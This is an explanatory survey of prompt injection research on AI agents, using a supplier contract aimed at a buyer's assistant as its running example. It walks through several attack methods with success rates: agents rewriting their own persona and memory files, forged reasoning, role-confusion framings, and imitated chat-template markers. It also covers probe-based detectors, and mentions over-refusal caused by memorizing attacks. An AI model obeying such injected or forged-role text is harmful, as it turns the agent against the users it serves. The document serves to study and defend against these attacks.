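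OpenClaw's security policy from May 2026 helps explain this. It lists attacks that rely only on prompt injection, without bypassing another control, under "Not vulnerabilities by design". It also treats anyone who can change the agent's configuration as a trusted operator. That makes sense for a person with an account on the computer, but in Zenity's demonstration the agent changed its own configuration because of a document from a stranger.

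Other developers offer stronger protection. Soulguard assigns the identity files to a separate user account, so the operating system blocks the agent from changing them. The agent can propose changes by editing a copy, but a person must approve them. Prompt Security's *soul-guardian* detects unauthorized changes after they happen and can restore an approved version. Wang and colleagues tested neither tool.

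Soulguard's lock doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it fails if the agent has administrator access to the computer. Such a lock could have stopped the recurring job in Zenity's demonstration from rewriting SOUL.md. If it had also covered the configuration file, it might have blocked the new chat channel.

Locking works better for SOUL.md than for MEMORY.md. A persona seldom needs to change, so an owner can reasonably review each edit, but a memory file is useful only if the agent can update it often. Soulguard's looser setting lets the agent edit a file freely and tracks the changes, which makes damage easier to find but doesn't prevent it. In the study, knowledge attacks succeeded more often than identity attacks. If the purchasing department locked SOUL.md, its agent would still start each session as the buyer's assistant, but a false note in MEMORY.md that the department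 always accepts this supplier's renewal terms could lead the agent to approve them.

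## Measuring who the model thinks is speaking, 2026

If the buyer's assistant slants its summary of a contract toward the supplier, it may have mistaken the supplier's paragraph for an instruction from someone it serves, or it may have recognized the paragraph as part of the contract and followed it anyway. A test that records only what the model does can't distinguish these failures, because both produce the same summary. A clearer signal of where text comes from would address the first failure, but the second calls for better training in whose instructions to follow.

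Ye and colleagues tried to separate these failures by looking inside the model. They argue that the first, role confusion, is the main cause of prompt injection. On their account, a model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds, and it gives text that sounds like a trusted role that role's authority, whatever the text's label.

### A classifier that can learn only the tags

Researchers often read information from a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples whose answers they know. Real conversations make poor training examples for a probe meant to measure who the model thinks is speaking. Text inside user tags (the markers and role word that the chat template puts around a user's message) nearly always reads like a request, and text inside reasoning tags reads like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on conversations could therefore score well by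 recognizing style, without measuring anything about the tags.

Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model they studied and made five copies of each passage, one each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. Their example passage is a snippet advertising a barbecue class. Since the words are the same in every copy, any consistent difference in the model's activations must come from the tags.

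They then trained a probe at each layer of the model. For a token with activations h, the probe computes

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) ÷ Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where r is one of the roles, w_r and b_r are numbers the probe learns for that role, and the sum covers all the roles. The "Userness" of a token is P(user | h), the probability that the probe assigns to the user role. Systemness, Toolness and Assistantness work the same way, and "CoTness" is the probability of the reasoning role, after "chain of thought". The scores for a token add up to 100%, so the probe divides every token among the roles even when none of them fits.

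The probe could have inferred the speaker from a token's position, because some models write their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final answer starts later in the sequence than a user's message would. The researchers added random filler to the other copies to offset this difference. They also excluded the tags themselves, so the probe could use only the tags' effect on the words between them. They accepted a probe only if it worked both on new passages of web text and on real conversations, a kind of text it had not been trained on.

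### The same words in the wrong tags

The first demonstration used a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, advised a beginner on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the answers 5%. When the researchers deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

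The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it gave the same reading without them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the text's style and its tags shift the model's activations in the same direction, and that style has the larger effect.

The important case for indirect injection is text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output. The researchers measured the Userness that four open models assigned to users' messages in 200 real conversations, then measured it again after moving each conversation into tool tags.

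| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by 3 to 12 points in the third column. It would have fallen to about zero if the tags determined who the models thought was speaking. The models' own answers kept their identity even better, with 85% to 98% Assistantness inside tool tags. The pattern was much the same from the early layers to the late ones, so the models did not correct their judgment of who was speaking as they processed the text further.

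In a contract, unlike in this test, an injected paragraph sits among pages of text that sound nothing like a user. Ye and colleagues also measured 100 attacks in which they hid a request inside a real web page, along with forged reasoning to justify it. The request averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, a much more even split than in the table, though the user role still scored higher.

Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and then treats it as one in later turns. An agent that did this could itself approve an action that a person was supposed to authorize.

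### From Userness to a stolen file

Ye and colleagues looked for a connection between probe scores and what the model did next, using their test in which a web page hides a command to upload a file of secrets. They built the agent on gpt-oss-20b and asked it to summarize Wikipedia articles.

The researchers kept the wording of the command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 framings. Some framings stated in plain words who had written the command, others imitated the message headers of various chat formats, and a few had nothing to do with its source. The probe scored only the words of the command, so a framing could affect the result only by changing how the model represented those words.

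Plain statements about the speaker did change Userness. Of the 212 framings, 24% attributed the command to the user, and these made up all of the top 5% by Userness. In the supplier's contract, the equivalent would be a sentence that attributes the next request to the buyer. A person would ask why the buyer was writing in the supplier's document, but a bare claim was enough to move the model's activations toward those of a genuine user tag.

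The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them into bands by Userness. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest, with a nearly steady rise between them. They could measure Userness before the agent began its response.

Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness itself predicts success, since claiming to be the user may work for other reasons and merely raise Userness as well. Their logistic regression included both Userness and the role each framing claimed. Among framings that claimed the same role, ten extra points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601, from a coefficient of 6.01). For a framing that attributed the command to the assistant, the fitted equation gives a success rate of about 10% at zero Userness and 70% at 50% Userness.

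All 1,000 attempts used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, which was already easy to divert. In an earlier test with a similar agent, ordinary injections worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on the other models. The 70% figure is evidence that Userness and compliance rise together, but it is a poor estimate of the risk to an agent built on a current frontier model.

### Borrowed reasoning

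It makes sense for a model to trust its own reasoning even more than a user's request, because reasoning would be pointless if the model had to recheck every conclusion before acting. Ye and colleagues placed forged reasoning in user messages and tool output to test whether models would trust it as their own. Six OpenAI models that had almost never complied with a set of 313 harmful requests did so about 60% of the time when forged reasoning was added.

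The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their argument. Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When the researchers had another model reword each forgery, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the rewording lowered the CoTness of the forged text from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%, less than the original forgeries.

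By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that leading closed models had become mostly resistant to the attack, but seemed to resist it by treating their own reasoning as unreliable, not by identifying where the text came from.

### Recognizing the speaker or recognizing the attack

This doubt is an example of what Ye and colleagues see as the wrong kind of defence. They hold that a model can resist an injection in two ways, a distinction they take from a study of role separation by Wang, Jiang and colleagues. In role perception, the model identifies a command as coming from a tool and ignores it, however the command is worded. In attack memorization, it recognizes a familiar pattern, such as a request to upload a file of secrets, and refuses because it was trained to treat such requests as attacks.

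Memorizing attacks and perceiving roles can be equally effective against the attacks in a benchmark, but only role perception would work against an attack unlike any in training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on memorization. Their evidence is that probes show role perception failing, and that models with excellent benchmark scores still fail against adaptive attackers.

They also argue that memorization makes a model less useful, and that more training would make it even less useful. A model that can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery can protect itself only by treating all reasoning-like text with suspicion, including its own. It then has to recheck conclusions it has already reached. It also becomes harder to supervise, because a person reading its reasoning can no longer assume that the model acted on it.

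A model that has learned to distrust uploads will also hesitate when its user, a buyer, asks it to upload a signed contract to the company's own archive. The buyer is entitled to ask for this, but the model judges the action rather than who requested it. Ye and colleagues object that this shifts control from people to the model's opinion of what is acceptable.

The argument about cost is persuasive, but the claim that resistance must come from either knowing who wrote a command or remembering similar attacks is less so. A model might instead ignore a command because it has nothing to do with the user's task. Under a similar rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, models should disregard instructions in a file that are clearly unrelated to the request. This test could miss an injection that is relevant to the task, as the supplier's paragraph is.

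The agent experiment is also hard to explain by memorization alone. Every attempt used the same command, so a memorized objection to sending out secrets should have applied equally to all of them. Yet gpt-oss-20b almost always resisted the command when its Userness was low and usually followed it when its Userness was high. Some framings may have resembled known attacks more than others, which would affect the comparison. But the simplest explanation is that this model's response depends on who it identifies as the speaker, which protects it when the identification is correct.

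### System text that fades with distance

The probes also help explain why models neglect instructions in long system messages. Ye and colleagues removed all the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a properly tagged system message 100 tokens in. The system message averaged about 5% Systemness in gpt-oss-20b, while untagged conversation text at the very start scored close to 100%. Even when the system message came first, Systemness dropped quickly as the message went on.

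In this model, "system" seems to mean something close to "near the beginning". The probe's training couldn't have produced this result, because the same passage appeared at the same position in every kind of tag. The result agrees with experiments by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models gave priority to whatever came first.

The readings predicted behaviour to some extent. The researchers took 160 prompts from the study by Geng and colleagues, in which a system instruction and a user instruction conflict, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which one gpt-oss-20b would follow. The predictions had an AUC of 0.74, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the model followed the user's instruction is ranked above one in which it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on prompt length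 reached only 0.59.

If the same holds for other models, it is a problem for agents that load several files into the system prompt each time they start. A safety rule near the end of a long AGENTS.md would carry the system label but might have little of the system's authority. Ye and colleagues warn that the effect of system training varies widely between models, and they tested only this one.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, checked behaviour in 14 open models. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios in which no single reply could follow every instruction, then moved the same text between positions, roles and written labels. When two conflicting instructions shared a system message, no model followed the second more than 36% of the time, as would be expected if system text fades.

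Their results across separate messages are less consistent. An operator's policy placed first, in the system message, lost most of its conflicts with later messages in every Qwen model. In the gpt-oss models, it won most of the conflicts in which the model acted. Early placement therefore gives a message authority in gpt-oss, the family that Ye and colleagues studied most closely, but not reliably in others.

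Laddha and colleagues also found an effect that role confusion alone doesn't explain. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, they sent the same labelled policy first, either as a real system message or as a user message. In every model, the policy took precedence less often as a system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. A model that ignored the tags would have shown no difference, so these models did respond to the role, but in the opposite direction from what their developers intended.

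### Reading a signal and changing it

The case for role confusion depends on three claims: that wording changes how the model represents the speaker, that this representation changes what the model does, and that the probe measures the representation correctly. Ye and colleagues have good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to establish because they changed the text and saw Userness and compliance move together, but the text might have affected each independently. A sentence attributing a command to the user could raise Userness and separately raise compliance by making the command seem like something the user would plausibly want.

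A direct test would change the model's activations while keeping the text the same. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a related signal in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave eight models pairs of conflicting instructions, one in the system message and one from the user. For example, one instruction asked for JSON and the other for plain prose. Every model could follow each instruction on its own, but when given both, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message only 10% of the time.

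Nevertheless, a probe applied to the model's activations at the last token before the reply predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, on data with equal numbers of each outcome. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the researchers had phrased them reached 80%, so the activations contained a good deal more information than those surface facts. Probes on two other models were nearly as accurate.

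But three standard ways of fitting the probe located the signal in three almost unrelated directions in the space of activations, although all three separated the outcomes well. On a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the average similarities between the directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30.

The researchers then tried to change the outcome by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, as in the work on persona vectors. They used four of the conflicts and counted only coherent replies. Adding the average of the directions from four probes, one for each conflict, raised the share of replies that followed the system's instruction from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. At least one reply was wrongly counted as a success. The system's instruction was to write in the present tense and the user's was to write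 in the past, but the reply used the future. The software that checked the replies counted it as obeying the system because it contained few past-tense verbs.

This experiment tested one model, and the signal concerned which instruction the model would follow, not who had written each one. It still matters for Userness because it shows that a probe can be very accurate and yet point in a direction that barely affects the model. Only a similar intervention could settle whether the user direction found by Ye and colleagues affects behaviour. For instance, an experiment could subtract that direction from the model's activations on the supplier's paragraph as it reads the contract, without changing the text.

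The work on ASIDE comes closest to testing whether a model's internal mark of a text's source affects which requests it follows. Zverev and colleagues changed only that mark, and the model followed more injected requests. But they had trained the model to use that particular mark, and an ordinary model may represent the source in some other way.

Evidence from outside the original team is encouraging but limited. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models and compared the Systemness of injected text in 2,000 attacks on each model with that of 1,000 harmless inputs. Systemness distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80, and failed attacks from harmless inputs with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.76. Successful attacks were easier to distinguish on both models, as role confusion predicts.

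A measure of attention did better, with 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. It records how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's instruction at the end of the prompt. The model's impression of who is speaking may therefore be only one part of what makes an attack work, or an earlier step toward the shift in attention. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and these made up 41% of the successful attacks on one of the models. Such wording might raise Systemness by itself, which complicates the comparison. Gupta and Tembey describe their use of the role probe as exploratory.

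The probe is linear, so it can find a role only if the model represents that role as a direction. Every model Ye and colleagues tested separated user from assistant this way, but many did not separate reasoning as cleanly, and gpt-oss-20b separated all the roles unusually well. The most striking graphs therefore come from the model best suited to the method. A high score also does not prove that a model has one feature for both "tagged as a user" and "sounds like a user". Two features could overlap along the direction the probe measures, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

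The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the probe needs access to activations that companies don't release for their leading models. Style may also matter more in some models than in others. Edelman and colleagues found in October 2026 that some models depend more on a message's content and others on imitation formatting, which challenges the claim that style decides who the model thinks is speaking. In the same paper, they turned role probes into detectors.

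In his note on the work of Ye and colleagues, Willison went further than the evidence when he took it as confirmation that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. The experiments show that several current models do this badly, which leaves open whether another model could do it well. Ye and colleagues include how to build firmer boundaries among their open questions.

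### A tone that might leak into the persona

Userness measures who the model thinks is speaking, but the supplier's paragraph is about who the model thinks it is, so it can work without sounding like the buyer. The paragraph looks more like a line from a system message, which is where identity is normally set. However, it comes near the end of twelve pages, where even genuine system text had low Systemness in gpt-oss-20b. The 212 framings varied the apparent source of a command and did not assign the agent a persona, so it isn't known how a role probe would score such a paragraph.

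Ye and colleagues suggest that a document might affect the model's persona without any such statement. Tags are supposed to convey identity as well as authority, because a model learns what character it is playing from the system message and its own earlier answers. If the model doesn't separate roles sharply, they reason, the mood of a document could affect its persona. A shopping agent that read an enthusiastic product page might become more enthusiastic itself and therefore recommend the product. The page would contain no command or false speaker for a filter to detect.

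The researchers call this "subconscious steering" and describe it in their paper as speculative and not empirically validated. The only evidence they report is a footnote in their online summary about some early testing, which gives no figures or description of the method. In that testing, unpleasant text about cockroaches on pages selling food did not reduce an agent's purchases, but they say that trust and scepticism did seem open to influence.

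An agent may recommend a product after reading a glowing page because it takes the praise as evidence that the product is good. This could also easily be mistaken for a leak, but the agent's character hasn't changed, though it may be wrong about the product. The supplier could benefit from the same credulity by describing its liability cap in warm and reassuring terms.

An experiment could test whether a model had only believed a document's praise or had also changed its persona. It would give the model the same contract terms in a neutral version and an enthusiastic one, then ask about something unrelated, such as a different supplier's offer. If the model were more enthusiastic about that offer after reading the enthusiastic version, this would suggest that its persona had shifted, because believing the praise should not change its opinion of another offer. Researchers could also compare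 the model's activations along a persona vector for enthusiasm as it began each answer, which would show whether the shift had happened before the model wrote anything.

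## Forged conversation markers and the probes that detect them, 2025–2026

An injection can misrepresent who is speaking through format as well as tone. A contract might contain text that imitates the markers a chat template puts between messages, along with a request in the buyer's name. *ChatInject* (2025) showed that imitating a model's chat template could raise the success rate of injections in AgentDojo from 5.2% to 32.1%. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presented Phantom, which searches for such imitations automatically and succeeded in about 80% of attempts against seven commercial agents.

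These attacks would fail if models relied only on special tokens and if document text could never produce one. Later work found that neither condition reliably holds.

### When an imitation becomes a real marker

Some common software for running open models converts typed characters that match a special token into the token itself, unless the developer turns on an option to prevent it. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an attack's success comes from the real token. They gave four open models the same forged text in two forms, one with special tokens and one with the markers split into ordinary tokens. They used InjecAgent, where an attack succeeds if the model calls the tool the attacker named. The table shows success rates for 400 attacks that tried to make each model do something harmful.

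| Model | Real special tokens | Same text in ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Splitting the markers also makes the input longer. When the researchers kept the special tokens and added the same number of tokens elsewhere, the success rate changed by at most 1.7 points, so length doesn't explain the drop.

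Most of the attack's success depended on the real tokens in every model except Qwen3-8B, where the text of the markers alone worked nearly as well. The reasoning Qwen3-8B does before it acts seems to matter. When the researchers suppressed it, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with real tokens rose slightly. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a model learns to treat a special token as the start of a new turn because the token appears only at real turn boundaries in training. With an imitation, the model has to infer the new turn from the text.

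Deng and colleagues had run a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B and found almost no effect: the probability of the attacker's action fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the measure already being at its maximum. When they applied the same measure to their own data, they also found a near-zero shift on Qwen, but a 40-point drop on Llama.

The option that splits markers helps, but it covers only tokens listed as special in the model's files. In many models, the markers around tool output are listed as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 had tool markers that the option left intact. The option also offers much less protection against an attacker who searches for other spellings. With the best spelling found for each model, the attack's success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of its rate without the defence.

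### Requests from a document and requests from the user

Current commercial models can follow imitation conversation markers made entirely of ordinary tokens. Edelman and colleagues showed this with forgeries that combined such markers with text that read like a real conversation. They measured the ratio of malicious tasks the models carried out when the tasks were injected to those they carried out when the user asked.

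For each model, they randomly drew more than 100 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, each with one ordinary task and one malicious task. In the control runs, the user requested the malicious task after the ordinary one was finished. In the injection runs, the user requested only the ordinary task, and the malicious request appeared in a tool's output.

| Model | Ratio | Tasks carried out when injected | Tasks carried out when the user asks |
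|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

At a ratio of 100%, a forged request is as effective as a real one. Opus 5's score of 103.6% differs from 100% by less than the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model prefers injections to its user's requests. It was protected in this test because it refused most of the malicious tasks, whoever requested them. This wouldn't help the buyer if the forged request were for something ordinary, such as sending the contract to a colleague. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 treated requests in tool output differently from the user's, but still carried out nearly two-thirds as many injected tasks as requested ones.

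In the tests, the attacker could put any text except real special tokens into the tool's output without escaping it. Escaping replaces characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes, so that text inside a field can't be mistaken for the field's edge. AgentDojo normally escapes tool output by writing it as YAML, so the ratios aren't comparable with its usual scores.

When the researchers restored the YAML format, GPT-5.4's ratio was still 86.6%, but the attack didn't succeed on Opus 5. They then switched to JSON and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks in the attack. The ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping reduced the effect somewhat, and the protection Opus 5 had with YAML didn't extend to JSON.

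A second test drew the user's tasks and the attacker's from the same pool of 24, covering bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. The attacker's request therefore didn't stand out as an unusual kind of task, although some requests, such as a payment to an outside account, would still look harmful in a tool's output. Injections succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of the six models tested. The rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro was 72.5%, although nearly all injections had succeeded against that model in AgentDojo.

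### Which cues the models use

To find out why the forgeries worked, Edelman and colleagues separated a message's content, which includes its meaning and style, from its structure, which includes the markers and layout around it. They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that appeared in the conversation only once, and asked it whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the true answer.

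One version packed several real messages into a single message with no imitation markers, so a passage could sound like a user but appear inside a tool result. The other added imitation markers to messages filled with random web text, which gave no clue about who sent them. A model that relied only on special tokens would answer correctly in both.

Imitation structure led Gemini 3.6 Flash to make mistakes, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation structure. Style, which Ye and colleagues had emphasized, is therefore only one of at least two cues.

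The exact balance of cues is uncertain because the results changed with the wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues do not claim that any model uses the same mixture in every setting. They also chose the most effective of several imitation formats for each model, so the structure test is closer to a worst case than the content test.

Laddha and colleagues found similar variety in open models, using conflicting instructions without any forgery. Placing the instructions in separate messages also made a large difference. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, the share fell from 85% to 26%.

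The experiment used real boundaries. If a model mistook an imitation for a real one, text near the end of a contract might gain the same advantage over earlier text, but the experiment didn't test this. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the buyer would be unlikely to hear about it.

### Why resistance to one cue doesn't transfer

A model trained to ignore misleading content could learn to rely on structure instead, without learning which structure is genuine. Edelman and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer small enough for them to see which tokens it used.

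The researchers generated artificial conversations between a user, an assistant and a tool. They drew the words in user messages and tool messages at random from two different distributions, so the model could learn to recognize the speaker from the words. The assistant's replies to the user and to the tool also had separate distributions, so the researchers could tell who the model treated as the last speaker by checking which kind of reply it predicted.

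Training had three stages, modelled on a real assistant's training. In the first, 90% of the conversations had no markers and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens. The second used clean conversations with real special tokens. The third added messages with words drawn from the wrong speaker's distribution, along with the correct replies, to teach the model to resist misleading content.

| Test | After the second stage | After the third stage |
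|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Misleading content only | Fooled | Correct |
| Imitation structure only | Correct | Fooled |
| Both together | Fooled | Still fooled in most cases |

After the second training stage, the model relied almost entirely on the words of the latest message. After the third, it relied on the most recent role label that seemed to open a message, whether the marker before it was real or an imitation. The training had fixed one weakness but created another, and the combined attack still worked.

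A mathematical construction shows why the training data couldn't prevent this. The researchers designed a two-layer model in which the attention paid to a role label depends partly on

s_real + η · s_fake

where s_real measures whether a real marker comes just before the label, s_fake does the same for an imitation, and η is a number from 0 to 1. With η = 0, the model ignores imitations and always finds the true speaker. With η = 1, it trusts them as much as real markers. In the last two stages of training, no conversation contained an imitation, so s_fake was always zero and η made no difference to the model's output. Nothing in that data favoured the safe value, and in the first stage ordinary-token markers had been a useful guide. The proof shows only that both kinds of model fit the data equally well, not which one training will produce.

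The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify the sender of a message. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and the other to resist imitation markers. The table shows how often each copy identified the sender correctly on injections left out of its training.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
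| Clean conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist new injections of the kind it had trained on, but almost none of this resistance carried over to the other kind. This may help explain why Opus 5 can beat Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark but have a worse ratio in AgentDojo, since the two tests use different attacks.

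The next step would be to train against both kinds together, which the experiment did not do. Edelman and colleagues accept that this might fix the forgeries they studied, but they expect the fix to be brittle because a model could again learn something narrower than the correct rule.

### Comparing the model's reading with the record

The software running the model records every message's true role, so a detector can compare that role with the one the model seems to assign. If the recorded role is "tool" but the model's activations indicate "user", the text probably imitates a user message.

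Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model directly. This caught every injection in one set of tests and raised no false alarms, but each check requires an extra question and answer, and an attacker can tamper with the answer. When they added a sentence telling the model how to answer questions about sources, detection fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

They then used a linear probe, which reads the model's activations and so doesn't depend on its answer. Ye and colleagues had trained their original role probe on single messages and left detection as an open question. The new probe was trained on whole conversations, in which real special tokens surrounded messages made of random tokens. Because the messages had no meaning, the probe had to learn how the model represents a message's role from the structure alone. For each token, it estimated whether the model was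 treating the text as tool output.

To check a document, the software runs the probe on every token and raises an alarm if the highest score for "not tool output" passes a threshold. Because it uses the highest score rather than the average, an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text. But a long document is more likely to cause a false alarm, since the probe has more tokens to misjudge.

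The researchers tested the probe on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, with 2,156 clean runs and several thousand injected ones. They kept only injections that had succeeded at least once in eight tries, since the model resisted the rest without help. They also limited the comparison to false-alarm rates (the share of clean examples flagged) between 0% and 1%. On both models, the probe detected more than 99% of the injections with no false alarms. It also caught the injections that had corrupted the model's own answers.

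In the same range, the probe beat even the best of more than 100 configurations based on the earlier method. It also beat classifiers trained on examples of injections, including forged markers. Such classifiers can learn the features of the attacks in their training data, whereas the role probe was trained without any attacks.

With zero false alarms in 2,156 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were a random sample of what an assistant reads. The injections also came from a fixed set. An attacker who could revise a forgery against the probe might evade it more often. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences this way.

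Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a probe can predict a model's behaviour accurately while reading a direction that barely affects that behaviour. Such a probe can still work as a detector if the direction reliably accompanies the behaviour. But if that correlation can break, an attack might change what the model does without changing what the probe reads.

The probe's main limit is that it detects only role spoofing. If the supplier's paragraph openly states that the reader is now the supplier's representative, the model may recognize the paragraph as part of the contract and still adopt the persona. The probe's result would then match the record, which lists the text as tool output, and the software would raise no alarm. A paragraph that sounded enough like a system message could change the result, but the probe learned to distinguish tool output only from user and assistant messages.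 Edelman and colleagues didn't test this kind of persona.

The probe also can't protect a buyer who pastes the contract into the chat box, because a message forged in the buyer's name would then match the record. Nor could the purchasing department add the probe to a commercial model, since only the company running the model can read its activations.

### The probes on Claude Opus 5

At least one developer already uses probes in its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. These probes look for more than a mismatch between roles, so they could catch a plain command that impersonates nobody. They might still miss the supplier's paragraph, which contains no instruction.

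Anthropic measured the effect with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In the coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, having already practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. In the computer-use tests, it practised directly on the 14 scenarios.

| Model and setting | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios with any success, without → with probes |
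|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, with reasoning | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, without reasoning | 0.41% → 0.18% | 8 → 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, without reasoning | 17.44% → 4.11% | 38 → 26 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding, with reasoning | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use, with reasoning | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use, without reasoning | 0.39% → 0.43% | 1 → 1 of 14 |

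The probes cut successful coding attacks on Opus 5 by more than half and on Opus 4.8 by about three-quarters. In two rows, a figure rose when the probes were on, probably because of chance variation between runs, since a detector is unlikely to help an attacker. All the successful computer-use attacks came from a single scenario, which is too little evidence to show whether the probes help there.

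These figures aren't directly comparable with the 99% detection rate of Edelman and colleagues, who tested different models and used only attacks that relied to some degree on impersonating the user. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate with its results, so they don't show how often the probes would flag an ordinary document.

In addition to checking what the model reads, some of the company's products use a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls. An attack that only slants a summary involves no such call, so only the check on what the model reads could stop it.

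### How many alarms are genuine

Because hostile documents are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose, hypothetically, that one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. In a million documents, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be correct.

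In general, if p is the share of documents that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are genuine = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Raising the detection rate would barely help, since only 0.99% of alarms would be genuine even if the detector caught every injection. Reducing false alarms would help much more. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make 8.7% of alarms genuine, and a rate of 0.01% would make 49% genuine. Nearly all of a detector's alarms can therefore be false even when a paper reports an excellent score at a 1% false-alarm rate.

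The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on which documents the detector scans. In the hireEZ data, roughly one CV in 1,400 contained hidden instructions. At that rate, about 6% of alarms from the same assumed detector would be genuine.

A purchasing department that processed 200 documents a month would get about two false alarms a month and, on average, one hostile document every four years. If each alarm blocked a contract until staff investigated it, they would check about 100 harmless contracts for every hostile one and might stop looking closely. The software could instead respond to an alarm by letting the assistant finish its summary but requiring the buyer's approval before it sent an email or changed a file. Two extra approvals a month would be a small burden, and the buyer would have a chance to reject a forged request to send the contract elsewhere.
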